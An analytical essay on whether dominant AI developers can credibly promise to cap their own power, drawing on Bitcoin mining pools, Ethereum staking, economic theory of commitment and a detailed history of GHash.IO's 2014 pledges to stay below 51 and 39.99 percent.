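# Whether dominant AI developers can credibly commit to limiting their own power

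## What power do mining pools, staking operators and AI developers hold?

A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because the promiser will later want to keep it or be unable to break it. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, have promised to limit themselves in various ways, but their record is shorter than that of blockchain operators. Since 2014, users of Bitcoin and Ethereum have asked several operators, each large enough to threaten the network it served, to cap their own size. Some promised to do so and one refused, and public data show much of what followed. How far this record applies to AI depends on how similar the operators' power is to that of AI developers, and the two are only partly similar.

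A blockchain is a ledger of payments that thousands of computers keep in identical copies. New payments enter it in batches called blocks, and somebody has to decide which payments go into the next block. Bitcoin assigns this job by a kind of lottery among people who use computing power to compete for it, while Ethereum assigns it to people who put down a deposit. On both networks, large intermediaries now do much of this work on other people's behalf.

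### Mining pools

Bitcoin miners find valid blocks by trial and error. Their machines compute hashes, which are numbers derived from a draft of the next block, until one falls below the network's current target. That hash makes the block valid and earns its finder new coins and fees. The network produces about 144 blocks a day, so a miner with one ten-thousandth of the hashrate, the network's total computing power, can expect to find a block roughly every 70 days, with about a one-in-seven chance of waiting more than twice that long.

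Mining pools smooth out this income. In an example from Bitcoin Optech, a technical resource for Bitcoin developers, one hash in a hundred is good enough for a block, and the pool asks its members to send in every hash that meets an easier standard, such as one in ten. Each of these hashes, called a "share", proves a tenth of the work that a block takes on average. Under the simplest scheme, the pool pays a tenth of a block's reward for each share, whether or not that member ever finds a block. Major pools mainly pay this way, according to *Hashpower allocation in Pay-per-Share blockchain mining pools* (2025). The pool needs capital to keep paying members when it finds fewer blocks than expected.

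A mining pool's members own the machines, but its operator controls the block template, the draft block that those machines work on. Under Stratum v1, the protocol that most pools adopted, a member receives so little data (it can be under 200 bytes) that the member cannot tell which payments the block includes or leaves out. *Securing Consensus from Long-Range Attacks through Collaboration* (2023) describes how the operator also sets rewards and punishments and decides who may join and who must leave, in return for a fee. The members' one strong source of leverage is that they can move their machines to a rival pool.

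The developers of Bitcoin Core, the program most nodes run, write the default rules for which payments the software accepts, but a rule takes effect for users only once pools apply it in their templates. *Who Sets Bitcoin's Mempool Policy?* (Kumar, 2026) dates seven changes to these rules. One lowered the minimum fee, which earned pools a little extra and required only a new setting. Pools with half the hashrate were already mining the lower-fee payments 43 days before Core released the change. Four other changes protected users of Lightning, a payment network on top of Bitcoin, but earned pools almost nothing. Pools with half the hashrate adopted those only 8 to 20 months after release.

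In early October 2026 Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* put Foundry USA at about 27 percent of the hashrate, AntPool at 21, F2Pool at 16 to 17 and ViaBTC at 10. No single pool is near half, but the top two together have about 48 percent. Mining may be more concentrated than these shares suggest. In *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025*, the pseudonymous developer 0xB10C (2025) grouped pools whose block templates closely resemble AntPool's and concluded that six template producers mined more than 95 percent of blocks.

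### Staking operators

Ethereum uses deposits instead of a guessing race. Anyone can deposit 32 ether, the network's currency, and run a validator, an account that proposes blocks and votes on those proposed by others. Validators earn rewards for doing this properly, and one that votes for two conflicting blocks loses some or all of its deposit. Owners who have less than 32 ether, or don't want to keep a server running, can hand their coins to a staking operator and earn income without selling them (Fortune, 2022). With liquid staking, the depositor also gets a tradable token that represents the deposit. Lido, the largest liquid staking service, issues one called stETH.

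Ownership and control are divided further in Lido than in a mining pool. Depositors own the ether, separate node operators run the validators, and holders of another token, LDO, vote on fees and upgrades through Lido's DAO. *Lido V3 Technical Paper* (Pshenichnyy, Mamin and colleagues, 2025) describes newer vaults in which the node operator can use the ether for validating but does not control its withdrawal.

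It is therefore debatable whether Lido counts as one operator. Lido had 21.18 percent of all staked ether on 30 June 2026, down from 23.93 percent six months earlier, according to its *GOOSE-2026 & EGGs-2026 H1 Report* (2026). The next largest shares belonged to Bitmine, a company that holds ether as its treasury, with 11.5 percent, and the exchanges Coinbase and Binance, with 10.9 and 7.9 percent. But one part of Lido, open to anyone who posts a bond, had about 430 operators, who managed about 750,000 of Lido's 9.13 million ether. The 21 percent figure overstates what LDO voters could do at once if Lido's operators would refuse a harmful instruction, but it is about right if one bad upgrade could affect every validator together. Lido acknowledges in its documentation that nominally independent operators may share software bugs, infrastructure providers and legal jurisdictions.

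Moving stake is slower than moving hashrate. A depositor can withdraw or sell the token, but anyone starting a new validator elsewhere in the first half of 2026 sometimes had to wait more than 70 days in the entry queue.

### What a given share permits

Bitcoin's software follows the valid chain with the most computing work behind it, and the 51 percent figure comes from that rule. A dishonest miner can pay a merchant while secretly building a rival chain that sends the same coins elsewhere. The miner publishes the rival chain once the goods arrive, and if it has more work behind it, the network drops the payment. For a miner who has a fraction *q* of the hashrate and is *z* blocks behind, the probability of ever catching up is (*q* / (1 − *q*))^*z* if *q* is below one half. If *q* is one half or more, the probability is 1, however long the merchant waits.

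The danger rises steeply before that point. The Bitcoin Wiki's *Majority attack* estimates that a miner with 10 percent of the hashrate succeeds about once in a thousand attempts against a merchant who waits for six blocks. 0xB10C put the chance that a miner with 40 percent would out-compete everyone else for six blocks at about one in two. Nobody has succeeded in a majority attack on Bitcoin, though some smaller currencies have proved vulnerable.

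A majority pool can also abuse its power in less visible ways. After the pool GHash.IO held 55 percent of the hashrate for about a day in 2014, the blog Hacking Distributed listed some of them: ignoring some of a competitor's blocks, excluding chosen payments, and demanding a ransom fee from particular users. It mainly argued that a majority does harm even if the pool behaves perfectly, because users must then trust a single party, and Bitcoin's whole appeal was that they didn't have to. It called for pools to stay below 25 percent because, above that share, no known fix would stop a pool from profiting by hiding the blocks it finds while rivals waste work on stale ones.

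A majority can block and reorder payments, but it cannot create coins beyond the schedule or spend coins whose keys it lacks. Feist (2021), in *What everyone gets wrong about 51% attacks*, attributes these limits to the users who run full nodes, programs that check every block and ignore any that breaks the rules. He compares this to the separation of powers, in which a party that controls the legislature must still obey the law. But if full nodes became so expensive that only exchanges and large stakers ran them, those few could change the rules together.

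Ethereum's thresholds follow from finality, the point at which a block counts as irreversible. Finality needs the votes of validators with two-thirds of the stake, so an operator with more than a third can block it by switching its validators off. *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, part of the network's own documentation, describes how the software responds with an "inactivity leak", in which absent validators gradually lose their deposits until the remaining ones again hold two-thirds of the stake. An attacker with 34 percent could also, in theory, make two rival chains final by voting on both at once. If the other 66 percent split evenly, each chain would have 34 + 33 = 67 percent. The attacker would lose its entire deposit, about 14 million ether at the totals of mid-2026.

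An operator with more than half of the staked ether can censor payments and rearrange recent blocks. With two-thirds, it can finalise blocks alone and reverse blocks that were already final, and the software's only remaining defence is the huge cost of acquiring that much ether. To stop the attacker, users, exchanges and honest validators would have to agree to switch to another chain, where they could destroy the attacker's deposit.

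### AI developers

A frontier AI developer controls its models and owns or rents the computers that run them. A mining pool, by contrast, relies on members who can take their machines elsewhere. If customers leave an AI developer, it still has its models. Customers also have nothing like a full node, which lets blockchain users reject decisions that break the rules.

AI developers hold several kinds of power, and a promise to limit one does not limit the others. A developer with a capability lead has models that can do what rivals' models cannot. Computing power determines how soon a developer can train its next model and how many copies of the present one it can run. Users give a developer reach and, over time, come to depend on it, since a firm that has built its work around a model suffers when the terms change. Revenue pays for the computing power. Political influence differs from the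 rest because it can shape the laws that might restrain them.

No single developer dominated in capability in late 2026. The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's model roughly matched that score within days. Hong also gave six models, including these two, real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In October, the top two had been different models from the same two companies, with Google closer behind than at any time since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

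The ranking also depends on what is measured. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that OpenAI's model set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a separate benchmark of commercially valuable work but judged it bad at software engineering.

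If any AI developers are dominant, they are a small group. As a rough measure of the group's lead in cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart reported that the best open-weight model, one whose files anybody can download, matched the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. Computing power is also concentrated by country. Bogaart and colleagues reported that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. They also found that additions of new capacity were growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, a developer that bought the same amount of hardware two years running would see its share of the new capacity fall by 60 percent. A developer that promised to cap its computing power would therefore lose ground to its competitors.

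AI has no clear threshold like the 51 percent of mining power that matters in Bitcoin. Bitcoin's threshold follows arithmetically from its protocol, so anyone who accepts the protocol also accepts the threshold. A developer whose share of the world's AI chips rises from 49 to 51 percent gains no definite new power. A six-month lead might matter enormously or hardly at all, depending on how quickly the leader can extend it. Any ceiling on an AI developer's power would therefore depend on someone's judgement, and the developer promising to stay below it would probably want a say in where it is set.

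### Size caps and control limits

Operators can restrain themselves in two ways. A size cap limits the share of a network, market or resource an operator will hold. A control limit restricts what an operator may do or decide alone, whatever its size.

A mining pool's size can be a poor guide to its power. Under Stratum V2's *Job Declaration Protocol*, members can build their own block templates, and the pool only counts shares and hands out rewards. A pool with 45 percent of the hashrate on those terms would have less say over payments than an ordinary pool with 20 percent. Such systems exist, but Kumar found them still too small to measure separately. In staking, Eridian's *Why doesn't Lido self-limit?* describes a proposal that would let stETH holders veto changes by Lido's DAO that they think would hurt them, but would not make Lido smaller.

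Size caps are easier to check for mining pools than for AI developers, because pools usually tag the blocks they mine and anyone can count them on the blockchain. AI has no public ledger of who uses which chips, and no agreed number at which to set a cap. That seems to favour control limits, such as a rule that a company may not release a model without an outsider's consent. But a control limit is of little use unless outsiders can tell whether the company obeys it.

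Promises of both kinds have one of four outcomes. A promise *held under pressure* if the promiser kept it despite having the means and a reason to break it. It *eroded* if the promiser weakened it, dropped it or let it lapse. It was *circumvented* if the promiser kept to the words but gained the forbidden power by another route, for instance through a partner whose share counts separately. It was *never tested* if the promiser never came close enough to the limit for it to constrain them.

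People can easily mistake an untested promise for a kept one. Several staking services have said they would stop growing at a set share, but when Eridian reviewed them, none had written the limit into code and none was large enough to have to act on it. A share that stays below a limit is also weak evidence of a kept promise, because Lido's share hovered around 32 percent for 19 months after its voters refused a cap. A promise should count as kept only if there is some sign that whoever made it could have exceeded the limit and would have gained by doing so.

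## When is a promise to limit one's own power believable?

People have to decide whether to rely on a promise before they know whether it will be kept. The promiser's sincerity is limited evidence, because someone who means the promise today may have good reasons to break it in five years. Economists and political scientists have therefore studied what could still make the promiser keep it then.

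### Why sincere promises fail

The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, used the example of a flood plain. Suppose a government does not want houses there and announces that it will never pay to protect any. If people believed the announcement, they would build elsewhere and the government would have nothing to protect. But people can see that once the houses are standing, dams and levees will be the government's best choice. So they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams and levees. This can happen even if the government is honest and far-sighted throughout.

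The problem comes from the order of events. In Kydland and Prescott's two-period version, people make a decision *x*₁ partly by guessing a later policy, *π*₂. A planner who could fix *π*₂ at the start would consider its effect on *x*₁. A planner who waits until the second period can no longer affect *x*₁, so ignores that effect and usually picks a different policy. The two choices agree only if *π*₂ doesn't affect *x*₁, or if that effect doesn't matter to the planner's goals. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that this problem doesn't require greedy rulers or conflicting interests and arises even in a society of identical households.

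Kydland and Prescott add that a dominant firm faces the same paradox when smaller firms react to its plans. They also explain why the powerful might want to limit themselves. Workers who controlled the state might rationally choose a constitution that stopped them from seizing capitalists' wealth, because people who expect to keep their savings save more, and the extra capital raises wages. Without the constitution, workers would be tempted to seize the savings as soon as they existed.

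Coase (1972), in *Durability and Monopoly*, found a related weakness in a monopolist that sells durable goods. Suppose ten buyers would each pay $100 for a machine, another ten would pay $40, and the machines cost nothing to make. The monopolist would like to sell ten at $100 and stop, for $1,000. But it could then collect another $400 by cutting the price to $40. Buyers who are able to wait foresee the cut and refuse to pay $100, so the monopolist ends up selling all twenty at $40, for $800. In the extreme case, where it can change its price at any moment, it loses all its market power. Kahn (1986), in *The Durable Goods Monopolist and Consistency with Increasing Costs*, showed that this extreme result requires constant marginal costs. If marginal costs rise with output, a monopolist that cannot commit still produces more at every moment than one that can, but it approaches the efficient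 total more slowly than it would with constant costs.

An operator that promises to stop growing is in much the same position, since each new customer is worth having when they arrive. Under reasonable assumptions, Coase's monopolist earns more by renting out its machines than by selling them, according to the Experimental Economics Center (2006). Because it still owns every machine, it bears the loss when rents fall, so it has little reason to flood the market.

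### Wanting to keep a promise and being unable to break it

Renting changes what the monopolist will want later. In 1991 the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle called commitments that work this way "motivational" and commitments that take the choice away "imperative."

Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, rejects the idea of motivational commitment. He argues that if everyone already has reason to stick to a plan, nobody needs to commit to it. He has a point, because such a promise adds nothing to the promiser's existing incentives and will last only as long as they do, which should worry anyone who relies on it. Still, the users of a network mostly care whether an operator will stay small, and they can rely on it to do so if growth would lose it money, whether or not its promise counts as a commitment.

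According to Sánchez-Cuenca, people commit themselves either by removing options or by attaching penalties to them. Hernán Cortés sank his ships in Mexico so that neither he nor his men could retreat. A dieter can still overeat after authorising his boss to cut his pay by 5 percent for every kilo he gains, but he will lose pay if he puts on weight.

*An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Schelling (1956) and later included in his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, examined how such costs work and how they fail. In one example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Nobody believes him if he only announces that $16,000 is his limit, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to give in.

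Schelling then pointed out that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. The third party should accept, because the bet pays nothing if the house sells for $16,000. A commitment therefore holds only as long as the person who can release the promiser refuses to do so, and this applies to a company's board or its outside evaluators as much as to the third party in a bet.

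The house buyer binds himself to gain an advantage over the seller. A promise of restraint is supposed to benefit the other side, but Schelling argued that being able to make one also benefits the promiser. Corporations, for example, have a legal right to be sued, and a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract.

Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, similarly distinguished credible threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage over a rival, from credible commitments, which are reciprocal acts that protect a relationship. He studied "hostages", things of value, such as a cash bond, that the promiser stands to lose by breaking its word. A bond makes cheating less attractive and can compensate the victim if the promiser cheats anyway. It may also show that the promiser expects to keep its word, since posting a bond costs little to someone who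 expects to get it back.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether powerful people are well-intentioned, so those who are need a way to show it. The legal scholars Posner and Vermeule suggest that a well-meaning American president could do this by, among other things, appointing members of the other party, making decisions in the open and accepting strict liability for abuses. Each of these tends to reduce the president's control. That may be why they are persuasive, since a president who planned to abuse power would most want to keep that control.

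### How English kings became able to borrow

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, give the best-known historical case of a ruler whose promises became believable. They write that a ruler can make promises believable by building a record of responsible behaviour or by accepting rules that leave no room to cheat, and that they have very seldom seen the first method succeed. The early Stuart kings of England did not manage it. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 for one year at 10 percent. He paid that year's interest, then refused to return the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They did not get their money back until 1628.

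After the revolution of 1688, Parliament had to agree to any change in the terms of a government loan. It could also audit how the government had spent its money, and the king could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. Parliament had already removed two kings, so the new king, William III, had reason to take the arrangement seriously. He also gained from it, because Parliament agreed to provide enough tax revenue, which let him fight a major war against France.

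Lenders responded quickly. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The government paid 14 percent on its first long-term loans in the early 1690s, 6 to 8 percent by the end of the decade and 3 percent by the 1730s. If lenders had still feared default, the extra borrowing should have pushed rates up.

The constitution's contribution is less clear. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argues that giving more people a veto can make a government's promises more believable, but that this depends on whose interests those people represent. In a later book, Stasavage found that the rise of the Whig Party, which drew support from commercial interests, did as much for British borrowing as the constitutional changes. A Parliament of people who owed money to the government's creditors might have used the same veto to help the king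 default.

Some rulers went further and strengthened people who could punish them. In a model by Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, summarised on adambrown.info, rulers encouraged merchant guilds because an organised guild made the rulers' promises to protect traders believable. Trade grew after the guilds formed, which is hard to explain if guilds were only cartels. But some of the guilds that survived into the era of modern states became cartels of a sort, seeking favours for themselves, so an outside body with enough power to enforce a promise can also misuse that power.

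Rules are also weak because the people who make them can usually change them. Sánchez-Cuenca points to Article 79 of Germany's Basic Law, which forbids any change to certain fundamental articles but can itself be amended. In 1985 the US Congress promised to balance the budget by 1991 when it passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which threatened automatic spending cuts if the government missed its targets. But the Act exempted some crucial programmes, and small overshoots triggered no cuts. Congress also rewrote the schedule in 1987, and the deficit in 1991 was $265 billion.

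Sánchez-Cuenca thinks weak promises of this kind are common because whatever makes a commitment hard to break also makes it hard to adopt. An operator can withdraw a limit it set in a blog post by publishing another post, but it will probably argue for longer before accepting a cap that it could raise only with its customers' consent.

### A test with numbers

A small calculation can show how much each of these conditions matters. Suppose an operator earns *c* per period while it stays under its cap and *a* per period once it exceeds the cap. In each period above the cap, outsiders catch it with probability *d*. Once caught, it earns only *p* per period, because customers leave or somebody imposes a penalty. The discount factor *r* is the value today of one unit of income next period, so an operator with *r* = 0.9 values $100 next period as much as $90 now.

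Keeping the promise for ever is worth *c* + *rc* + *r*²*c* and so on, which adds up to *c* / (1 − *r*).

Call the value of breaking it *V*. The operator gets *a* now. Next period it has either been caught, and has an income worth *p* / (1 − *r*) ahead of it, or has escaped and is back where it started:

*V* = *a* + *r* [ *d* × *p* / (1 − *r*) + (1 − *d*) × *V* ]

Solving for *V* gives:

*V* = [ *a* + *r* × *d* × *p* / (1 − *r*) ] / [ 1 − *r* (1 − *d*) ]

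An operator that cares only about income keeps its promise if *c* / (1 − *r*) is larger than *V*. The first row of the table is the starting point, with *c* = 10, *a* = 12, *p* = 6, *d* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.9, and each later row changes one of these numbers.

| Situation | Value of keeping | Value of breaking | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 71 | Yes |
| Breaches are hard to see (*d* = 0.05) | 100 | 101 | No |
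| Temptation grows (*a* = 30) | 100 | 104 | No |
| Income under the cap shrinks (*c* = 7) | 70 | 71 | No |
| The operator stops caring about the future (*r* = 0.4) | 16.7 | 17.5 | No |

In the starting case, the prospect of customers noticing a breach and leaving is enough to sustain the promise without a court, a contract or a regulator. This is the strongest theoretical argument that voluntary restraint can work. But the promise then fails in four different ways, even though its wording stays the same. With *d* = 0.05, a breach goes unnoticed for 20 periods on average, compared with two at the start, so the punishment comes too late to matter much. A growing temptation to break the promise also makes it fail, even if outsiders are as watchful as before.

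The last row matches what North and Weingast say about war. Kings who feared for their survival cared much more about funding this year's army than about being able to borrow next year, and they often defaulted. A company that expects to go bankrupt, or thinks the next few months will decide its industry, might reason the same way.

Rearranging the comparison shows how the conditions trade off. The promise holds if

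*a* − *c* < *r* × *d* × (*c* − *p*) / (1 − *r*)

The left side is the extra income from one period above the cap. The right side is the income the operator loses if outsiders catch it, multiplied by the chance *d* that they do and discounted because the loss starts a period later. With the starting values of *c*, *p* and *r*, the right side is 36 × *d*. An operator that gains 2 per period by cheating will therefore keep its word only if outsiders have at least a 5.6 percent chance of catching it each period. If they have a 50 percent chance, it will keep its word until the gain reaches 18.

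A hostage in Williamson's sense, such as a bond the operator forfeits if outsiders catch it breaking the promise, adds to the right side. Suppose the bond is 5, half of one period's income under the cap. Breaking the promise is then worth slightly less than 100 in both the second and third rows, so the promise holds again. The bond has to grow with the temptation. If *a* rose to 100 and breaches were as visible as at the start, the bond would have to exceed 160.

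The calculation assumes that somebody can still punish the operator after it breaks the cap. When the promise is to limit power, though, the extra power gained by breaking it may protect the operator from punishment. If the operator would earn at least as much after a breach comes to light as it did under the cap, *p* is no lower than *c* and the right side is zero or negative, so even perfect detection would not help. A limit on power therefore has to stop the operator before it becomes powerful enough to escape punishment.

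The numbers are invented, and the model is simplified. It assumes the operator is a single person with fixed aims, but the managers tempted to break the promise may not be the people who made it. It also leaves out conscience. An operator that would hate to break its word has a reason to keep it beyond protecting its income, but outsiders can't see that reason and may not want to depend on it.

### Six questions for each promise

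1. Is the limit measurable? In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to others. As Schelling notes, it had never fixed the amounts each country would otherwise get, so nobody could have checked whether it added or subtracted anything, and the plan was hard to believe.

2. Can the promiser control it? An operator decides how many customers it accepts, but its share of a market also rises when a rival shuts down. A promise about something that the operator only partly controls gives it a ready excuse, and makes an honest failure look like a breach.

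3. Who can see a breach? This sets *d*. If only employees can check, *d* may be low, particularly if they would risk their jobs by speaking up.

4. What does a breach cost, and would anyone really impose that cost? Punishment often hurts the people who carry it out. Customers who have threatened to leave an operator at 30 percent may decide that 30.5 is not worth the trouble of moving. Schelling's remedy was to attach a small penalty to each step, so that nobody has to choose between a drastic response and none.

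5. Who can change the promise, and how fast? Kydland and Prescott suggested that new economic rules should take effect only after a two-year delay, which would remove most of the temptation to rewrite them for immediate advantage. A promise that its maker can revise overnight offers little protection at the moment when it starts to hurt.

6. What do rivals do? If they accept the same limit, an operator gives up less by keeping to it. If they keep growing, its income under the cap may shrink, as in the fourth row of the table, until a promise that once paid for itself no longer does.

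## What happened when Bitcoin's largest mining pool promised to stay below 40 percent?

GHash.IO, the largest Bitcoin mining pool for much of 2014, made three promises that year. In January it said it would avoid reaching 51 percent of the hashrate, in June it said it would never attack the network, and in July it said it was not aiming to exceed 39.99 percent. The pool had started only in July 2013, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *GHash.IO*. It shared its accounts with CEX.IO, an exchange that also sold cloud mining, in which customers pay for computing power that the company runs.

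### January: precautions against 51 percent

In early January the pool's share of new blocks jumped from 32 to 42 percent in 24 hours. SiliconANGLE reported in *GHash.IO mining pool getting too big, Bitcoin community calls for diversification* (2014) that posts urging miners to leave had taken over Bitcoin's Reddit forum. A day later the share had fallen to 38 percent, and CoinDesk wrote in *Bitcoin Miners Ditch Ghash.io Pool Over Fears of 51% Attack* that the calls seemed to be working.

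Luck could explain much of that fall. A pool with a steady 40 percent of the hashrate finds about 58 of a day's 144 blocks on average. The standard deviation is √(144 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 6 blocks, which is 4 percentage points. The pool's share of blocks could easily have gone from 42 to 38 percent in a day without any miners leaving.

The company responded with a press release. NewsBTC's *GHash.IO Releases Official Statement on 51% Hashing Power Threat* quotes its main promise, to "take all necessary precautions to prevent reaching 51% of all hashing power". As precautions, the pool would temporarily stop admitting new mining facilities, and CEX.IO would let its customers direct the computing power they had bought to other pools. The company also said it had no intention of attacking Bitcoin, because harm to Bitcoin would put its own hardware investment at risk.

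In July, SiliconANGLE's *Did GHash.io deliver another empty promise?* (2014) said the pool had promised to stay below 40 percent and had broken that promise in June. The January reports don't support this. They mention only a 51 percent limit, and the pool already had about 40 percent when it made the announcement.

### June: more than half of the blocks

*In GHash Bitcoin Trusts* (2014), a post on the blog Hacking, Distributed, reported on 13 June that GHash.IO had mined 51 percent of blocks over 12 hours. Ittay Eyal and Emin Gün Sirer, two Cornell researchers who wrote for the blog, then counted 55 percent over almost 22 hours ending that morning. *The Bitcoin Mining Arms Race* (Matonis, 2014) quotes their start and end times to the second.

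Jeffrey Smith, an executive of both GHash.IO and CEX.IO, denied that the pool had controlled 51 percent for 12 hours. In *An Interview With Jeffrey Smith, CIO of GHash.io*, he told Bitcoin Magazine that he would be glad to see proof. He may have been right about the pool's share of computing power. Only about 72 blocks are mined in 12 hours, and a pool with 45 percent of the computing power would find 37 or more of them about one time in six. The longer count is harder to explain by luck, since a 45 percent pool would find that many blocks only about once in 70 tries. But a pool with exactly half would do so about one time in seven, and Eyal and Sirer seem to have picked the period after seeing the blocks. GHash.IO certainly mined most of the blocks for a day, and its true share of computing power was probably close to half or above it.

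This time miners did leave. BitFury, which made mining machines and ran many of its own, moved 1.5 petahashes (1.5 × 10¹⁵ hashes a second) out of the pool and said it would move more within 72 hours, according to CoinDesk's *BitFury Pulls 1PH/s of Mining Power from Ghash.io Amid Community Uproar* (2014). SiliconANGLE (2014) reported on 17 June that somebody had also flooded the pool's website with traffic until it went down. When CEX.IO published its response later that month, the pool's share was 31 percent. The power BitFury moved was probably only a percent or two of the network, so many other miners must have left too.

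The company responded defiantly. CoinDesk's *Ghash.io* reported that the company opposed "temporary solutions", which it said would only postpone the problem until a pool again grew too large. It also objected to critics' calls to discourage miners from joining, saying this went against fair competition. Yet in January it had promised to do much the same thing by closing the pool to new facilities, a commitment that had weakened by the time it was needed.

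The order of events suggests that miners, rather than the company, caused most of the fall in GHash.IO's share of mining power. The company was still arguing against short-term limits after its share had fallen by more than 20 percentage points. *The Miner's Dilemma* (Eyal, 2014) makes the fall sound like an act of restraint by saying that GHash.IO reduced its relative mining power after the backlash.

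### The promise never to attack

In its June statement, GHash.IO promised only that it would not misuse its share of mining power or its control over blocks. It did not agree to limit either. CoinDesk summarised the statement in its headline as a promise never to launch a 51 percent attack. In 2013, somebody had already used the pool's computing power to cheat a gambling site, BetCoin Dice, by placing bets and cancelling the losing ones before the network had confirmed the payments. The blog Hacking, Distributed blamed GHash.IO for the theft, while CEX.IO said it had no connection with the theft.

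People who trusted the promise mostly thought that keeping it was in the pool's interest. Princeton CITP's *Bitcoin Mining Now Dominated by One Pool* (2014) gives two such arguments. The first is that theft by the pool would destroy confidence in Bitcoin, wiping out the value of both the stolen coins and the pool's future mining income. The second is that GHash.IO led a coalition of miners, so its power would last only as long as they stayed. According to the post, the second argument may not settle the matter, because the pool could use the proceeds of theft to pay members a bonus for staying.

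Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put numbers on the lost income in Liberty Street Economics' *Bitcoin* (2014). At $400 a coin, a group with 51 percent of the hashrate would earn $734,400 a day and spend about $300,334 on electricity, leaving a profit of $434,066. With a daily discount factor of *r*, an attack that ended this income would cost the group

$434,066 × *r* / (1 − *r*)

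With *r* = 0.999, that comes to about $434 million, more than most frauds could bring in. The paper predicted that the protection would weaken in 2016, when the number of new coins per block would halve and the daily profit would fall to $66,866.

This calculation probably overstates what GHash.IO's operator stood to lose, because it treats the pool as a single owner. The pool charged no fee, and most of the profit belonged to its members. If they could move their machines to another pool afterwards, the operator would lose only its exchange business and the income from its own machines. Hacking, Distributed added that mining machines soon become obsolete, so a miner that expects newer hardware to overtake its own has less future income to protect.

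Pick (2014), in *GHash commits to 39.99% hashrate cap at mining summit*, reports that nobody noticed any suspicious activity while the pool had more than half of Bitcoin's hashrate. This counts in the company's favour, because it had said in January that it had no intention of attacking. It kept to that when it may have had the means, though only for a day and with no obvious reason to attack. The pool made its firmer promise in June, after losing its majority, which it never regained.

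### July: "not aiming to overcome" 39.99 percent

CEX.IO held its round table in London on 9 July. The company's summary, *51% Discussion* (2014), lists fifteen participants, including Sirer, Matonis, several investors and hardware makers, and three people from GHash.IO and CEX.IO. It does not list Discus Fish, the second-largest pool. The participants agreed that no technical fix was ready and that they would have to rely on temporary measures, which the company had rejected a few weeks earlier.

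In the summary, GHash.IO states that it is "not aiming to overcome 39.99%" of the network's hashrate. If it approached that level, it would ask miners to move their hardware to other pools. It would also encourage other pools to publish similar statements. Accounts of the pledge worded it differently. CoinDesk's *GHash Commits to 40% Hashrate Cap at Bitcoin Mining Summit* used "cap" in the headline, but the text reported that the pool would do all it could to limit its share. On its own blog, which Pick quotes, the pool invited others to declare that they "won't overcome" 39.99 percent "as well", implying that GHash.IO had already said the same.

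| Promise | Share at about that time | What GHash.IO said | What would have broken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 38 to 42% | It would take "all necessary precautions" against reaching 51% | Nearing 51% without taking them |
| June | 31% | It would never launch a 51% attack | An attack |
| July, summary of the round table | 34.6% | It was "not aiming to overcome" 39.99% and would ask miners to leave | Trying to pass 39.99%, or failing to ask |
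| July, blog | 33% | Other pools should say they "won't overcome" 39.99% "as well" | Passing 39.99%, if the blog meant that GHash.IO was making the same promise |

The difference would have mattered if the pool had grown again. If new miners had kept joining and pushed it past 40 percent, the company could truthfully have said that it never aimed to pass that level. But the company's English was rather clumsy (it wrote "overcome" for "exceed"), so it may not have intended this loophole.

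The summary includes no penalty for exceeding the limit, no auditor, and no plan for what the pool would do if miners ignored the request to leave. It sets up a committee of Bitcoin companies to fund a technical fix, but GHash.IO and CEX.IO were to head the committee. Matonis, who attended for the Bitcoin Foundation, a trade group, wrote that participants generally saw the pledge as "very unenforceable". They also wondered what the pledge would mean once other pools reached the same size.

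The pledge named no auditor and gave no period over which to count the pool's blocks. The missing period was perhaps the more serious omission, because anyone could count the blocks. A pool with a steady 37 percent of the hashrate would, by chance, mine more than 39.99 percent of the blocks on nearly one day in four. Without an agreed period, critics could have announced a breach after a lucky day, and the pool could have dismissed a real breach as luck.

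GHash.IO also had stronger tools than a request. SiliconANGLE contrasted its pledge with that of BTC Guild, a rival pool that planned to address the same problem by raising fees and closing registration to new members. A fee would have given GHash.IO's miners a reason to leave without any persuasion. But Smith had told Bitcoin Magazine in June that the pool would never charge one and that doing so would betray its long-standing members, which ruled out the simplest way to keep the pledge. In January the pool had also said that 45 percent of its power came from BitFury machines rather than independent miners. If CEX.IO controlled even half of those machines, it could have lowered the pool's share by several points by moving them itself.

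### Is 40 percent low enough?

The summary does not explain the choice of 39.99 percent, and developers quickly objected to the number. Carvalho (2014), in *Mining Hashrate Caps*, told the Bitcoin developers' mailing list about the pledge on 17 July. Mark Friedenbach replied within hours with a table of the chances that a miner with 40 percent could reverse a payment. For a payment six blocks deep, the usual standard of safety at the time, the chance was 0.50398.

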